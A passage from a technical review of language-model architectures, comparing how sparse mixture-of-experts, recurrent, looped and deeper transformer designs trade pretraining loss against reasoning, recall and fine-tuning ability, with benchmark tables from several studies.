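Sparse models do not always reason worse, even in the experiments of Nakamura and colleagues. When models had few active parameters, adding experts lowered task loss and raised accuracy on arithmetic too. Denser models did better only at larger active sizes. All the models were trained on the same number of tokens, so those with the same number of active parameters used nearly the same training compute. At a low compute budget, sparser models were therefore better at both knowledge and reasoning.

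The task scores of Tian and colleagues' matched pair point the same way:

| Benchmark | Dense, 6.1 billion parameters | Ling-mini-beta, 0.85 billion active |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.1 | 53.1 |
| GSM8K | 59.2 | 58.0 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 23.7 | 29.8 |
| HumanEval | 31.7 | 35.4 |
| LiveCodeBench (recent programming problems) | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| BBH (difficult BIG-Bench tasks) | 48.0 | 35.7 |
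| Average of nine mathematics tests | 32.9 | 34.7 |
| Average of eight programming tests | 36.9 | 39.8 |

On mathematics and programming, the sparse model was at least as good as a dense model that took seven times the compute. The average may overstate the programming lead. Ling-mini-beta scored 51.8 on HumanEval-Plus but only 35.4 on HumanEval, although HumanEval-Plus has the same problems with stricter tests. The evaluators may have used different prompts or scoring for the two. Without HumanEval-Plus, the programming lead falls from 2.9 points to 0.9. The sparse model's 12-point deficit on BBH is much larger than most of the differences, and the researchers do not explain it. With only one training run per model, it is hard to know whether sparsity caused it.

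Abnar and colleagues compared models at different levels of sparsity, with training budgets of up to 10²¹ FLOP. On tests of language understanding and world knowledge, the relation between pretraining loss and error was the same at every level of sparsity. On reading comprehension, where the passage supplies the answer and stored facts are less useful, denser models did slightly better at equal loss. Abnar and colleagues suggest that denser models benefit from more computation per token. The comparison did not include multi-step arithmetic or programming, so it does not contradict the decline on GSM8K.

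A sparse model can even score better on tasks than a dense model with a slightly lower loss. *DECO* (2026) reports that a small sparse model had higher average task accuracy than its dense counterpart, despite a higher perplexity on web text (30.14 versus 29.76). However, the difference in loss is only about 0.013 nats, and a single pair of small models could differ this way by chance.

Li, Xuyang and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, set a harder test for sparse models by matching total parameters, training compute and the amount of distinct text. They first tuned the designs of both kinds of model. A sparse model needs less compute per token, so it must process more tokens to use the same total compute, which means repeating the corpus when the data is also matched. Even with this repetition, sparse models with about 20% of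 their parameters active predicted held-out text better than dense ones at both 3 and 7 billion total parameters.

Their benchmark scores give more qualified support. At 7 billion parameters and with fresh text, the sparse model scored 15.5% on GSM8K, compared with 13.3% for a dense model trained with nearly twice the compute. With repeated text, it scored 11.2%, and its MMLU score fell from 33% to about the level of random guessing. Because the dense model used more compute, these lower scores do not refute the claim about equal resources. But they do show that the sparse model's benefit on tasks depended heavily on fresh text, even though repetition did little harm to its loss.

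Commercial models are also evidence against the idea that sparse models are inherently poor at reasoning. Nakamura and colleagues name Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 among the leading mixture-of-experts models, and their developers had strong reasons to want good mathematics and programming. However, the developers also used far more data and extensive training after pretraining, and nobody outside these companies can compare the models with dense versions at equal loss.

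### How much of the saving reaches reasoning

With enough data and a moderate number of experts, nearly all of the efficiency gain in pretraining loss seems to carry over to arithmetic and programming. The best evidence is the matched pair from Tian and colleagues, which shows a roughly sevenfold efficiency gain with no general decline in either area, though the BBH result is a reason for caution. Nakamura and colleagues' results imply that, beyond the best number of experts for reasoning, further efficiency gains in loss either don't help reasoning or make it worse, while factual recall continues to improve.

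The amount of training text may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Ling-mini-beta had about 57 training tokens per total parameter. Nakamura and colleagues' widest 128-expert model had fewer than 2.5, since the dimensions they give imply more than 50 billion parameters. Developers who add experts faster than they add useful text could see a large efficiency gain in pretraining loss with little improvement in reasoning.

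This explanation still needs a direct test. Nakamura and colleagues trained one model on a trillion tokens, which raised its TriviaQA score from 28% to 54% but its GSM8K score only from 32% to 36%. They attribute the small gain in arithmetic to a shortage of good mathematical text, since most of the added tokens came from the general web. But that model had only 16 experts, so the run does not show whether more data would help the models with 128 or 256.

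## Recurrent models with fixed memory: copying and recall

Recurrent models replace a transformer's attention with a memory that stays the same size however long the text becomes. The best of them match transformers on pretraining loss, but they are worse at repeating or looking up exact details from earlier in the text. Few tokens in ordinary writing depend on this ability, so the weakness hardly affects the average loss.

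### What attention keeps and what a fixed state saves

For each token, an attention layer computes three vectors: a key, a value and a query. It compares the current query with the keys of all earlier tokens and returns an average of their values, with most weight on the best matches. The model must keep every key and value in memory, so its memory use grows with the length of the text. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the length.

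A recurrent layer instead keeps a state, a table of numbers of fixed size, and updates it at each token. State-space models such as Mamba belong to this family, as do designs known as linear attention. Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026), in *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, give the simplest form, where k, v and q are the key, value and query and S is the state:

Sₜ = Sₜ₋₁ + kₜvₜᵀ

outputₜ = Sₜᵀqₜ

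The output is the sum of all earlier values, each weighted by how well its key matches the query. Poor matches still contribute, so stored items interfere with one another as the state fills up. Newer designs erase old content to make room. A forget gate shrinks the old state by an amount that depends on the current token, and the delta rule overwrites what the state held under a similar key. Gated DeltaNet, a layer in several recent models, uses both.

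The saving is largest when the model generates text, because each new token takes the same time and memory however long the text is. *An Empirical Study of Mamba-based Language Models* (Waleffe, Byeon and colleagues, 2024) predicts that a model with only four attention layers would generate text up to eight times as fast as a transformer on long inputs. Training on short inputs saves less. *Zoology* (Arora, Eyuboglu and colleagues, 2023) calculates that a recurrent RWKV model with 351 million parameters needs 31% less compute than a similar transformer to process 2,048 tokens.

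### Counting the bits

A short argument by Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues (2024), in *Repeat After Me*, shows why no fixed state can copy arbitrarily long strings:

1. A state of b bits can take at most 2ᵇ different values.
2. A vocabulary of D tokens allows Dᴸ different strings of length L.
3. Once the model has read the string, its output depends only on the state, so it can produce at most 2ᵇ different copies.
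4. If all strings are equally likely, the chance of an exact copy is at most 2ᵇ/Dᴸ.

Reliably copying a string of L tokens from a vocabulary of size D takes about L × log₂D bits. A state of 1,000 numbers with 32 bits each holds 32,000 bits, and each token from a vocabulary of 50,000 takes 15.6 bits, so the model can reliably copy at most about 2,050 tokens. For a string ten tokens longer, the chance of a perfect copy is below 10⁻⁴⁶.

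A transformer avoids this limit because its memory grows with the input. Jelassi and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can find where the last few tokens occurred before and output the token that followed them.

The limit is less strict for ordinary text, which is more predictable than random tokens and so takes fewer bits to store. Many models also have much larger states than the one in this example. Experiments are needed to determine whether they learn to use the space.

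### Copying strings and reading phone books

Jelassi and colleagues trained transformers and Mamba models with about 160 million parameters to copy random strings of up to 300 letters. Training the transformers took about a hundredth as many examples as training the Mamba models. Since 300 random letters take only about 1,400 bits to store, a lack of memory is unlikely to explain Mamba's slow learning.

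In another test, they trained models on strings of up to 50 tokens and then gave them longer ones. Mamba's accuracy dropped to zero almost immediately, while the transformers' declined more gradually. In a related task, the models had to find a short sequence in a string and output what followed it. When the short sequence came after the string, the recurrent models again did poorly on inputs longer than those in training. When the short sequence came first, they handled longer inputs perfectly, because they could ignore everything that did not match.

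They then compared pretrained Pythia transformers and Mamba models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Both families were trained on the Pile with the same tokenizer, and Mamba generally had slightly lower perplexity at a given size. If loss alone predicted ability, Mamba should have done at least as well as Pythia.

One test put a phone book in the prompt, rather than in the training data as in the earlier mixture-of-experts experiments, and asked for one person's number. The smallest transformer, at 410 million parameters, beat the largest Mamba when the phone book had 70 or more entries, and also beat it at copying passages of web text. On questions about a passage, a transformer and a Mamba with 2.8 billion parameters each were about equal for short passages, but Mamba got worse faster as the passages grew longer. This comparison used only 50 questions for each length, so the phone-book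 result is better evidence.

### How an average hides one ability

Arora and colleagues looked for this weakness in the pretraining loss itself. They trained 17 models on the Pile, including transformers, RWKV and designs such as Hyena that mix tokens with long convolutions, which are weighted sums with fixed weights. They picked out tokens that complete a pair seen earlier in the same text but at most 1,250 times in the training data. For example, if a text has mentioned Tim Rice, "Rice" is such a token when "Tim" appears again. Predicting it requires associative recall, the ability to retrieve something from earlier in the text when given part of it.

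These recall tokens made up only 6.4% of the total but accounted for 82% of the average perplexity gap between transformers and the other designs. The table gives losses in nats per token for models with 351 to 360 million parameters. Arora and colleagues built the simple convolution model for the study.

| Model | All tokens | Recall tokens | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2.25 | 0.69 | 2.36 |
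| RWKV | 2.28 | 1.34 | 2.35 |
| Hyena | 2.31 | 1.34 | 2.38 |
| Simple convolution model | 2.40 | 1.79 | 2.44 |
| The same with three attention layers | 2.15 | 0.67 | 2.19 |

The overall gap is a weighted average, where f is the share of recall tokens:

overall gap = f × (gap on recall tokens) + (1 − f) × (gap on other tokens)

The overall loss gap between RWKV and the transformer is 0.064 × 0.65 − 0.936 × 0.01, or about 0.03 nats, so RWKV looks almost as good overall. On recall tokens, however, RWKV's loss of 1.34 corresponds to a typical probability of 0.26 for the right token, compared with 0.50 for the transformer. Making the model larger was a poor remedy, since a transformer with 70 million parameters predicted recall tokens better than a Hyena model with 1.4 billion.

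Newer recurrent designs have narrowed the gap but not closed it. Lindqvist and Orvieto repeated the test with four of them, at about 340 million parameters and 15 billion training tokens. The best, Kimi Delta Attention, had a loss 0.02 nats lower than the transformer's on ordinary tokens but 0.12 nats higher on recall tokens. When the earlier mention was at least 512 tokens back, its loss was 0.33 nats higher. Its average loss was still about 0.018 nats lower than the transformer's, because only 1.7% of tokens in their text required recall.

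Li and Merrill (2026), in *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level*, evaluated a transformer and a pure Gated DeltaNet model, each with 1 billion parameters and trained on matched data. Late in training, the two had roughly the same overall loss. The recurrent model's loss was 0.10 to 0.20 nats higher on tokens that completed a repeated five-token sequence, but lower on nouns, verbs and other content words that did not repeat earlier text.

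This fits the earlier finding that swapping a transformer for Mamba hardly changes the relation between pretraining loss and task loss, because those tasks were mostly short multiple-choice questions that require little retrieval from a long text. But a coding model has to repeat function names exactly as an earlier file defines them, so recall may matter more for coding than its share of the loss suggests.

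### The comparison at 8 billion parameters

Waleffe and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, ran the largest controlled test. They trained a transformer, a pure Mamba-2 model and a hybrid, each with about 8 billion parameters, on the same 3.5 trillion tokens. Each run took roughly 1.8×10²³ FLOP by the usual estimate. The hybrid had 24 Mamba-2 layers, 28 feed-forward layers and only 4 attention layers. The researchers did not match the models on loss.

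| Test | Transformer | Mamba-2 | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 75.9 | 77.7 | 77.7 |
| ARC Challenge | 43.8 | 48.1 | 47.7 |
| MMLU, with five solved examples | 50.1 | 48.7 | 53.6 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (questions about a passage) | 53.4 | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Average of 12 standard benchmarks | 53.2 | 54.7 | 55.8 |
| Average of nine tests with long documents | 40.7 | 34.3 | 40.8 |
| Average of 13 artificial long-text tests | 77.6 | 52.1 | 82.0 |

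Pure Mamba-2 beat the transformer on the average of the standard tasks but fell far behind on long texts. On the phone-book task, the transformer was nearly perfect up to 4,096 tokens, the length of its training texts, while Mamba-2 failed beyond about 1,000. The hybrid answered perfectly up to 5,500 tokens. In an earlier run, Mamba models often gave numbers with many of the right digits in the right places, so the state had kept an approximate record of each entry.

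The pure Mamba models had a different problem on MMLU. After an earlier run on 1.1 trillion tokens, the two models scored 28% and 29%, close to guessing, while the transformer scored 46%. When Waleffe and colleagues removed the lettered options from the prompt and compared the probabilities of the full answers, all three models scored 38% or 39%. The Mamba models had as much knowledge as the transformer but had not learned to connect an answer to its letter. With 3.5 trillion training tokens, the gap shrank to 1.4 points, but more training did not fix the phone-book failures in the same way.

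The hybrid recovered nearly everything that pure Mamba-2 had lost, and it beat the transformer on all 12 standard benchmarks, none of which required writing out a calculation or a program. Its remaining weakness appeared after both models were trained further to handle 32,000 tokens. The hybrid then scored 42% on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts from two documents, while the transformer scored 48%. Waleffe and colleagues suspect that irrelevant documents disrupt the recurrent state. But the hybrid did better than the transformer on a version of HotpotQA with different filler text, so the weakness may depend on how the test is built.

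### Lack of space or lack of training

Some of the deficit comes from how developers train recurrent models. In *Mimetic Initialization Helps State Space Models Learn to Recall*, Trockman, Harutyunyan and colleagues (2024) changed only the initial parameters of Mamba models, so that the state hardly decayed and queries already tended to match related keys. This made the layer behave more like attention. A Mamba-2 model with a state dimension of 32 then copied about as well as a normally initialised one with 512. The new initialisation also let models learn to copy strings of about 4,000 tokens, while normally initialised models had struggled at 1,000. The models still could not copy strings much longer than those in training.

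Lindqvist and Orvieto found that, with a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, a layer whose state had S numbers could learn to retrieve about S/32 pairs. A single layer of the size used in their language models, trained directly on recall, retrieved 3,442 of 4,096 pairs.

Ordinary pretraining left most of this capacity unused. When pretrained models read a 2,048-token passage followed by a copy, the transformer predicted 95% of the copy's tokens correctly. A DeltaNet model predicted 56%, only slightly more than it could guess without having seen the passage. After fine-tuning on copying, the DeltaNet model reached 99.8% even at 4,096 tokens, but its accuracy on text it had not seen before fell from 49% to 22%.

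A milder treatment worked better. For the last 20% of pretraining, it repeated some sentences later in the same text and gave extra weight to tokens that distant context helped to predict. Accuracy at extracting facts from documents rose by an average of 18.5 points across the four recurrent designs. The loss on long-distance recall tokens fell to that of a normally trained transformer. However, perplexity on two general language tests rose by an average of 2.0.

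Recall improved while general prediction got worse, and a developer who chose training methods by pretraining loss alone would have rejected the change. The change also helped transformers, so some of the gap between them and recurrent models may remain when both use it.

### Hybrids in 2025 and 2026

Most developers have dealt with the recall problem by keeping a few attention layers. NVIDIA's Nemotron-H, Alibaba's Qwen3-Next and Moonshot AI's Kimi Linear all combine attention layers with recurrent ones. *Balancing Memory Pathways* (2026) reports that such hybrids often match or beat models that use attention throughout. These hybrids also differ from their competitors in data and training, so they are weaker evidence about architecture than two models trained the same way on the same data.

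The Allen Institute for AI provided such a pair at 7 billion parameters. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) describes a model largely comparable to the transformer Olmo 3, except that recurrent Gated DeltaNet layers replace the attention layers that covered only a window of recent tokens. The hybrid scored higher on standard evaluations and needed less compute as it scaled. Because the recurrent layers replaced only this windowed attention, the result does not show that recurrence can replace attention over the full text.

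Li and Merrill compared the hybrid and the transformer token by token to find where the hybrid's lower loss came from. Its loss was lower by 0.038 nats on content words, 0.024 on function words such as "the" and "of", and close to zero on long repeated sequences. The hybrid was also better at tracking which person or object had which attribute, while the transformer was better at closing brackets opened earlier in the text. The hybrid's gain therefore came mainly from tracking what a text describes, without getting worse at copying.

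The two kinds of layer in hybrids seem to have different roles. *Who Asks, Who Answers* (2026) finds that the recurrent layers build the query and the attention layers use it to retrieve the answer. Cooper, Diakonikolas and colleagues (2026), in *Expressivity-Efficiency Tradeoffs for Hybrid Sequence Models*, prove that hybrids can solve certain copying and recall tasks with a small model and little working memory. For these tasks, a pure recurrent model needs a large state and a transformer needs a long attention window. In the paper's experiments on artificial tasks, trained hybrids beat pure models with up to six times as many parameters.

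For hybrids, efficiency gains in loss seem to carry over to standard benchmarks and to most kinds of recall. The evidence on reasoning is thinner. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) reports that hybrids with several shares of attention all failed to become reliable at two-hop reasoning, which requires combining two facts. It gives no details of the runs, so we cannot yet tell whether the recurrent layers caused the failure.

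## Depth, repeated layers and attention heads: better reasoning at the same loss

Adding too many sparse experts can lower a model's loss while harming its arithmetic. Some other design changes improve reasoning by more than you would expect from the pretraining loss. Most of them involve a model's depth (the number of layers each token passes through) or the reuse of layers.

Kaplan and colleagues found that loss depends strongly on a model's size but only weakly on its shape. In *Scale Efficiently*, Tay and colleagues (2021) tested whether this also holds for task performance by pretraining and fine-tuning more than 200 transformer configurations with 5 million to 30 billion parameters. Task performance depended strongly on both shape and size, and pretraining perplexity was often a misleading guide to it. They recommended a "DeepNarrow" strategy of adding layers before width. Because they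 tested the models after fine-tuning, their results do not separate what a model learned in pretraining from how well it adapted afterwards.

### Growing a model by copying its middle layers

Stacking saves compute by training a shallow model first and deepening it in stages. Saunshi, Miryoosefi and colleagues (2024), in *On the Inductive Bias of Stacking Towards Improving Reasoning*, developed a version called MIDAS. For a model with 24 layers, it works as follows:

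1. Train a model with a single block of four layers.
2. Copy the middle block and insert the copy next to the original, which gives eight layers.
3. Continue training. The copied layers start out identical but are free to change.
4. Repeat the copying and training until the model has 24 layers.

The cost of a training step is roughly proportional to depth, so the early stages are cheap. If stage i gets a number of steps proportional to i², the average step costs this fraction of a full-depth step:

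(1³ + 2³ + … + 6³) / (6 × (1² + 2² + … + 6²)) = 441/546 = 0.81

Training is therefore 1.24 times as fast. The table compares MIDAS on this schedule with ordinary training on the same data, for models with about 1.5, 2 and 8 billion parameters. The speedup for the largest model was 1.26. The loss is measured on UL2, a training objective that mixes filling gaps in a text with continuing it.

| Final depth | Training | Validation loss | Factual recall | Questions about a passage | Arithmetic word problems |
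|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers | Ordinary | 1.996 | 13.2 | 33.3 | 23.5 |
| 24 layers | MIDAS | 2.009 | 11.7 | 36.3 | 29.0 |
| 48 layers | Ordinary | 1.926 | 15.2 | 39.1 | 27.1 |
| 48 layers | MIDAS | 1.929 | 15.7 | 40.2 | 38.2 |
| 72 layers | Ordinary | 1.841 | 21.1 | 39.6 | 34.9 |
| 72 layers | MIDAS | 1.844 | 21.8 | 40.0 | 43.1 |

In each of the two larger pairs, the ordinary model's loss is 0.003 nats lower, so a mismatch in loss cannot explain the higher scores with MIDAS. On word problems, the 48-layer MIDAS model scored three points higher than the ordinary 72-layer model, which had about four times as many parameters and a loss 0.09 nats lower. These tests used an external calculator for the arithmetic, but MIDAS also led by 6 to 7 points without it at the two larger sizes.

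Some of this may be chance. Five MIDAS variants at the smallest size, with different schedules and block sizes, scored between 27.0 and 33.3 on word problems, though all five beat the ordinary model's 23.5. But copying layers does not help by itself. An older method that copies the last block instead of the middle one did worse than ordinary training on word problems at both sizes where Saunshi and colleagues tried this schedule.

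On the harder GSM8K problems, the base models scored too low to show much difference. After fine-tuning, the 2-billion-parameter model scored 10.4% with MIDAS, compared with 5.3% with ordinary training. The 8-billion-parameter model scored 15.2% with MIDAS, compared with 12.3%.

The researchers also wrote artificial tasks called reasoning primitives, which need almost no stored knowledge. In one task, variable assignment, a prompt might be "a=1, b=2, c=a, d=b, d=?". The model has to get from d to 2 through the intermediate variable b. MIDAS did better on problems with zero or one intermediate variable, but both models performed at chance on problems with two. After fine-tuning on only 64 examples, MIDAS scored more than 20 percentage points higher on problems with one or two intermediate variables.

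### Running the same layers several times

A looped transformer passes each token through the same layers repeatedly. Twelve layers run twice have an effective depth of 24 and take about as much compute as 24 separate layers, but have half as many layer parameters. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained looped and ordinary models on 250 billion tokens of the Pile. The ordinary 24-layer model had about 1 billion parameters.

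| Model | Layers run per token | Perplexity | Factual recall | Questions about a passage | Arithmetic word problems | Reasoning primitives |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 layers, run once | 24 | 7.40 | 11.2 | 33.9 | 29.3 | 47.5 |
| 12 layers, run twice | 24 | 7.90 | 9.3 | 30.8 | 34.3 | 51.2 |
| 12 layers, run once | 12 | 8.16 | 8.2 | 26.9 | 26.7 | 35.7 |
| 8 layers, run three times | 24 | 8.19 | 8.5 | 30.8 | 28.4 | 55.3 |
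| 8 layers, run once | 8 | 8.75 | 6.3 | 22.7 | 17.1 | 33.0 |
| 4 layers, run six times | 24 | 8.79 | 6.7 | 26.2 | 24.8 | 56.9 |

Two pairs of finished models in this table have nearly the same loss. A model that runs eight layers three times is within 0.004 nats of an ordinary 12-layer model, and one that runs four layers six times is within 0.005 nats of an ordinary eight-layer model. In both pairs, the models recall facts about equally well, but the looped model is better at questions about a passage, word problems and especially the primitives.

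The looped models needed two or three times as much compute to reach that loss, so looping does not save compute by this measure.

At equal compute, the benefit to reasoning is less clear. All the looped models beat the 24-layer model on the primitives, but only the 12-layer looped model was clearly better at word problems. A variant that looped only the middle layers had a lower perplexity of 7.81 but scored 28.3 on word problems, slightly below the ordinary model, so the 12-layer looped model's score of 34.3 may be partly luck.

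Saunshi and colleagues then tried to keep the benefit without the higher loss. They trained an ordinary 24-layer model with an added penalty that encouraged successive blocks of layers to have similar parameters. With blocks of four layers and a strong penalty, perplexity was 7.38, almost the same as with ordinary training, but the word-problem score rose from 29.3 to 36.4 and the score on primitives from 47.5 to 57.2. Other block sizes gave smaller gains of 2 to 4 points on word problems, and a weak penalty lowered the score on primitives. This result is still more useful than the looped models' scores, because the penalised and ordinary models have the same depth and nearly the same loss and compute per token.

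### Plots of task score against loss

Both studies also measured task scores and validation loss at regular intervals during training and plotted one against the other, as Du and colleagues had done for models of different sizes. If loss fully determined ability, the points for two training methods would fall on the same line, even if one method reached a given loss sooner.

The height of a line gives the score at a given loss, and its slope gives the number of points gained as loss falls. In a hypothetical example, an ordinary model scores 25% at a loss of 2.1 nats and gains 4 points when the loss falls to 2.0. A second model that scores 30% at 2.1 nats and also gains 4 points keeps a constant lead of 5 points. If it gains 6 points instead, its lead grows as training continues, because the same reduction in loss raises its score more.

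In the looping study, the lines for factual recall were close together. The looped model's line was higher on questions about a passage and on word problems, and the model did well on the primitives at most points in training. MIDAS showed a similar split between recall and reasoning.

The looped models in these plots used more compute per token than the ordinary models with the same number of layers, so a higher line doesn't mean better reasoning for the same compute. The models' final losses also differ, so comparing the lines at equal loss sometimes requires extending one of them beyond its data. The finished models with matching losses can be compared directly, and they show the same pattern.

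### Sequential steps and stored facts

Saunshi and colleagues propose that many reasoning problems need a long sequence of steps but not many parameters, while recalling facts needs parameters to store them. They tested this by training small models to add lists of three-digit numbers without writing out intermediate steps. On lists of 32 numbers, a single layer run once was never correct, the same layer run 12 times was correct 99.6% of the time, and 12 separate layers were always correct. The extra parameters of the 12-layer model therefore barely improved accuracy over repeating one layer.

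They also prove that a looped model can, in principle, simulate written step-by-step reasoning, with one loop for each step. If this is why looping helps, it may help less in models that already write out long solutions, since writing also gives them more sequential steps.

Depth alone cannot explain the results for MIDAS or for the models trained to have similar blocks, because the ordinarily trained models had the same depth. Repetition must also affect what the layers learn. The copied blocks remained similar after MIDAS training, and the researchers suspect that this encourages the model to apply one general operation several times. *Inside the Loop* (2026) supports this idea with an artificial task that requires following a permutation step by step. Looped models learned the task, while ordinary models of the same effective depth did not, even with eight times as many parameters.

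Looped models may also reason better because they are easier to train on difficult patterns. Gong, Liu and Teng (2025), in *What Makes Looped Transformers Perform Better Than Non-Recursive Ones*, compared a model that runs one attention layer once with a model that runs it three times. Both quickly learned the simple sequences in an artificial language. The ordinary model then stopped improving on the complex ones, while the looped model's accuracy on them rose from 45% to 55% later in training. They conjecture that looping changes how the loss responds to changes in the parameters, making training less likely to stall. But the looped model also had three times the effective depth, so its advantage could come from the extra sequential steps rather than easier training.

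### Looping at equal compute

The most careful later test supports the higher loss but not the better reasoning. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, trained 116 models with an effective depth of 20, using up to 2×10¹⁹ FLOP. They kept the first two and last two layers separate and looped the middle ones up to eight times. Their equation extends the Hoffmann law:

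L = E + A/(N_once + r^φ × N_rec)^α + B/D^β

N_once is the number of parameters used once per token, N_rec is the number in the looped block, and r is the number of times the block runs. The exponent φ measures how well repeating the block substitutes for adding separate blocks. If φ were 1, running a block four times would lower the loss as much as having four separate blocks, and if it were 0, the repeats would not lower the loss at all.

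They estimated φ at 0.46, so four runs of a block are equivalent to about 1.9 separate blocks. A looped model with 410 million parameters reaches the loss of an ordinary model with 580 million, but takes as much compute to train as one with 1 billion. At equal compute, running the block four times raised the loss by 0.05 to 0.08 nats. Better connections between the loops raised φ to 0.65, so the penalty depends partly on how the loops are connected.

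When Schwethelm and colleagues repeated the fit with task loss, they estimated φ at 0.58 for factual recall and 0.71 for reading comprehension, so looping harmed these tasks less than it harmed the pretraining loss. For word problems and reasoning primitives, the differences between looped and ordinary models were no larger than those between random seeds.

This result is compatible with the claim that reasoning suffers less than the loss does, but it does not reproduce the large gains on primitives, and the disagreement is unresolved. One possible reason is scale, since the earlier 24-layer run took about 1.5×10²¹ FLOP by the usual estimate, 70 times the largest budget in the main experiment. However, Schwethelm and colleagues also trained one larger pair with about 4×10²⁰ FLOP, and the two models were still about equal on primitives. Their use of educational web text instead of the Pile,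 and of task loss instead of accuracy, may also contribute to the disagreement.

At a larger scale, *Loop the Loopies!* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compared a looped mixture-of-experts model, which ran each layer twice, with an ordinary one. The looped model had 20 billion total parameters and the ordinary one had 30 billion, but the looped model overtook it after about 600 billion tokens. The researchers matched the time per training step, but they estimated that the looped model did about 1.4 times as much computation in its layers. The eight benchmarks covered mostly knowledge and common sense, with no arithmetic or programming. The comparison shows that looping can be practical on current hardware, but it provides little evidence about reasoning at equal loss. In a separate test on a small model, looping helped most when each layer ran twice.

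Results differ on a very small training corpus. In *Loop Before You Leap*, Hotta, Kobashi and colleagues (2026) trained models on 100 million words, repeated about ten times, and tested whether they preferred grammatical sentences to ungrammatical ones. Going from 12 to 48 ordinary layers lowered the training loss from 1.88 to 1.26 but also lowered the grammar score from 75.2% to 70.8%, probably because the deeper models memorised more of the repeated text. A model that ran 12 layers four times scored 76.2%. This was only one point above the ordinary 12-layer model, a difference that could be chance, so most of its advantage over the 48-layer model came from avoiding the extra parameters.

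Looping can also fail. *Looping Beyond Twice* (2026) describes a small mixture-of-experts model whose perplexity rose from 26.3 to 27.6 when its six layers ran three times, even though this took far more compute. Its average accuracy fell slightly. In some other looped runs, the loss spiked and never recovered.

Adding loops to an already trained model is even harder, because its layers have not learned to process their own output. *Inner Loop Inference for Pretrained Transformers* (2026) reports that running any range of layers three times in Google's Gemma2-2B lowered its accuracy on the pronoun test WinoGrande, in some cases almost to chance. *Training-Free Looped Transformers* (2026) found that simply repeating layers also lowered accuracy by several percentage points, but that keeping the repeated layers' outputs closer to what the later layers had seen in training prevented the drop.

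### Attention heads in GLM-4.5

*GLM-4.5* (2025), a technical report from Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, gives another example of reasoning improving without a lower loss, this time in a commercial-scale model. The model is a mixture-of-experts with 355 billion total parameters, 32 billion of them active. It has 96 attention heads per layer, while a conventional design with the same width and head size would have 40. The developers write that the larger number "does not improve training loss compared to models with fewer heads" but consistently raises scores on reasoning benchmarks such as MMLU and BBH.

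Extra heads make attention require more computation, so there was no reason to add them based on loss alone. The developers did not publish the scores for this comparison, the size of the models or the number of runs, so readers cannot judge how large the effect was or whether it was tested at the full 355 billion parameters.

The benchmarks also leave some doubt about whether more heads improve reasoning. Many BBH tasks require several steps, but more heads might raise MMLU scores merely by helping the model match an answer to its letter, which Waleffe and colleagues' pure Mamba models had failed to do.

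The developers also made GLM-4.5 deeper and narrower than its competitors, with 92 layers of width 5,120, while DeepSeek-V3 has 61 layers of width 7,168. They report that deeper models reasoned better, which agrees with the DeepNarrow strategy. However, they do not say whether the deeper models had the same loss, so only the result on attention heads is evidence that models with equal loss can differ in ability.

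## Optimizers and long training: what survives fine-tuning

Most of the comparisons so far tested base models, but users usually get a fine-tuned one. Two base models with the same loss can respond differently when fine-tuning changes their parameters. One may learn a new task easily, while the other learns it less well or forgets more of what it learned in pretraining. This matters for two common ways of lowering the loss, training for longer and using a better optimizer (the algorithm that sets how much each parameter changes at each training step).

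### Equal loss on artificial text

In *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, Liu, Xie and colleagues (2022) generated three artificial corpora. The first came from a random grammar, the second from a hidden Markov model, which picks each word according to an unseen state that changes at random, and the third from OPT, an existing language model, restricted to its 2,000 most common tokens. Because they knew the true probability of every token, they could calculate the lowest possible loss for each corpus, which was 3.196, 3.758 and 1.865 nats. They trained models to fill in hidden tokens rather than predict the next one, and the larger models came very close to the minimum.

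A model at the loss floor gives every token its true probability, so any two such models make the same predictions. Their equal average loss therefore can't mask different predictions, the way it masked weak recall in recurrent models. Liu and colleagues looked for differences with a linear probe, which trains a simple classifier on the vectors the model computes and leaves the model itself unchanged. On the grammar corpus, for example, the classifier had to name the grammatical category that generated part of a sentence.

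They found three ways to get nearly the same loss but different probe results:

- Longer training: accuracy kept rising after the loss had stopped falling.
- Larger models: these beat smaller ones by 6.9 points on the grammar corpus, 4.5 on the hidden Markov corpus and 2.0 on the OPT corpus.
- A different training algorithm: the researchers added an objective designed to make the model transfer badly. The loss was 3.206 instead of 3.204, but accuracy fell from 89.9% to 83.1% on one grammar task and from 49.2% to 42.3% on another.

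They also considered an imaginary lookup-table model whose internal vectors are the true probabilities. Its loss is as low as possible, but the probe scored only 71.2% and 39.7% on the same two tasks. Ordinary training evidently gives a model useful internal structure beyond what its predictions contain.

### Flatness

Liu and colleagues explain these differences by flatness, which means how little the loss rises when something disturbs the parameters. At a minimum of the loss, a small random disturbance with variance s² in each parameter raises the loss on average by about

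rise in loss ≈ (s²/2) × Tr(H)

H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. Its trace, Tr(H), is the sum of the curvatures along each parameter, so a smaller trace means a flatter minimum.

On a third grammar task, the normally trained model had a trace of 8.0 and an accuracy of 55.7%, while the model trained to transfer badly had a trace of 19.3 and an accuracy of 50.2%. The same small disturbance would therefore raise the second model's loss about 2.4 times as much. Models also became flatter as their size increased at nearly constant loss, with the trace falling from 19.8 to 12.6 and accuracy rising from 40.4% to 50.5%.

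Training can find flat solutions without aiming for them:

1. Text is partly unpredictable, so even a model at the floor makes errors on each batch of text, and training keeps adjusting its parameters.
2. These adjustments push the parameters back and forth around the set of best solutions.
3. The pushes are strongest in the directions where the loss curves most.
4. Over many steps, the parameters drift towards solutions with less curvature.

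Liu and colleagues proved this for plain stochastic gradient descent with very small steps, but their experiments used AdamW, the standard optimizer for language models. The link from flatness to better transfer is less certain, because they proved it only for a one-layer transformer on an artificial language of matching brackets and observed a correlation elsewhere.

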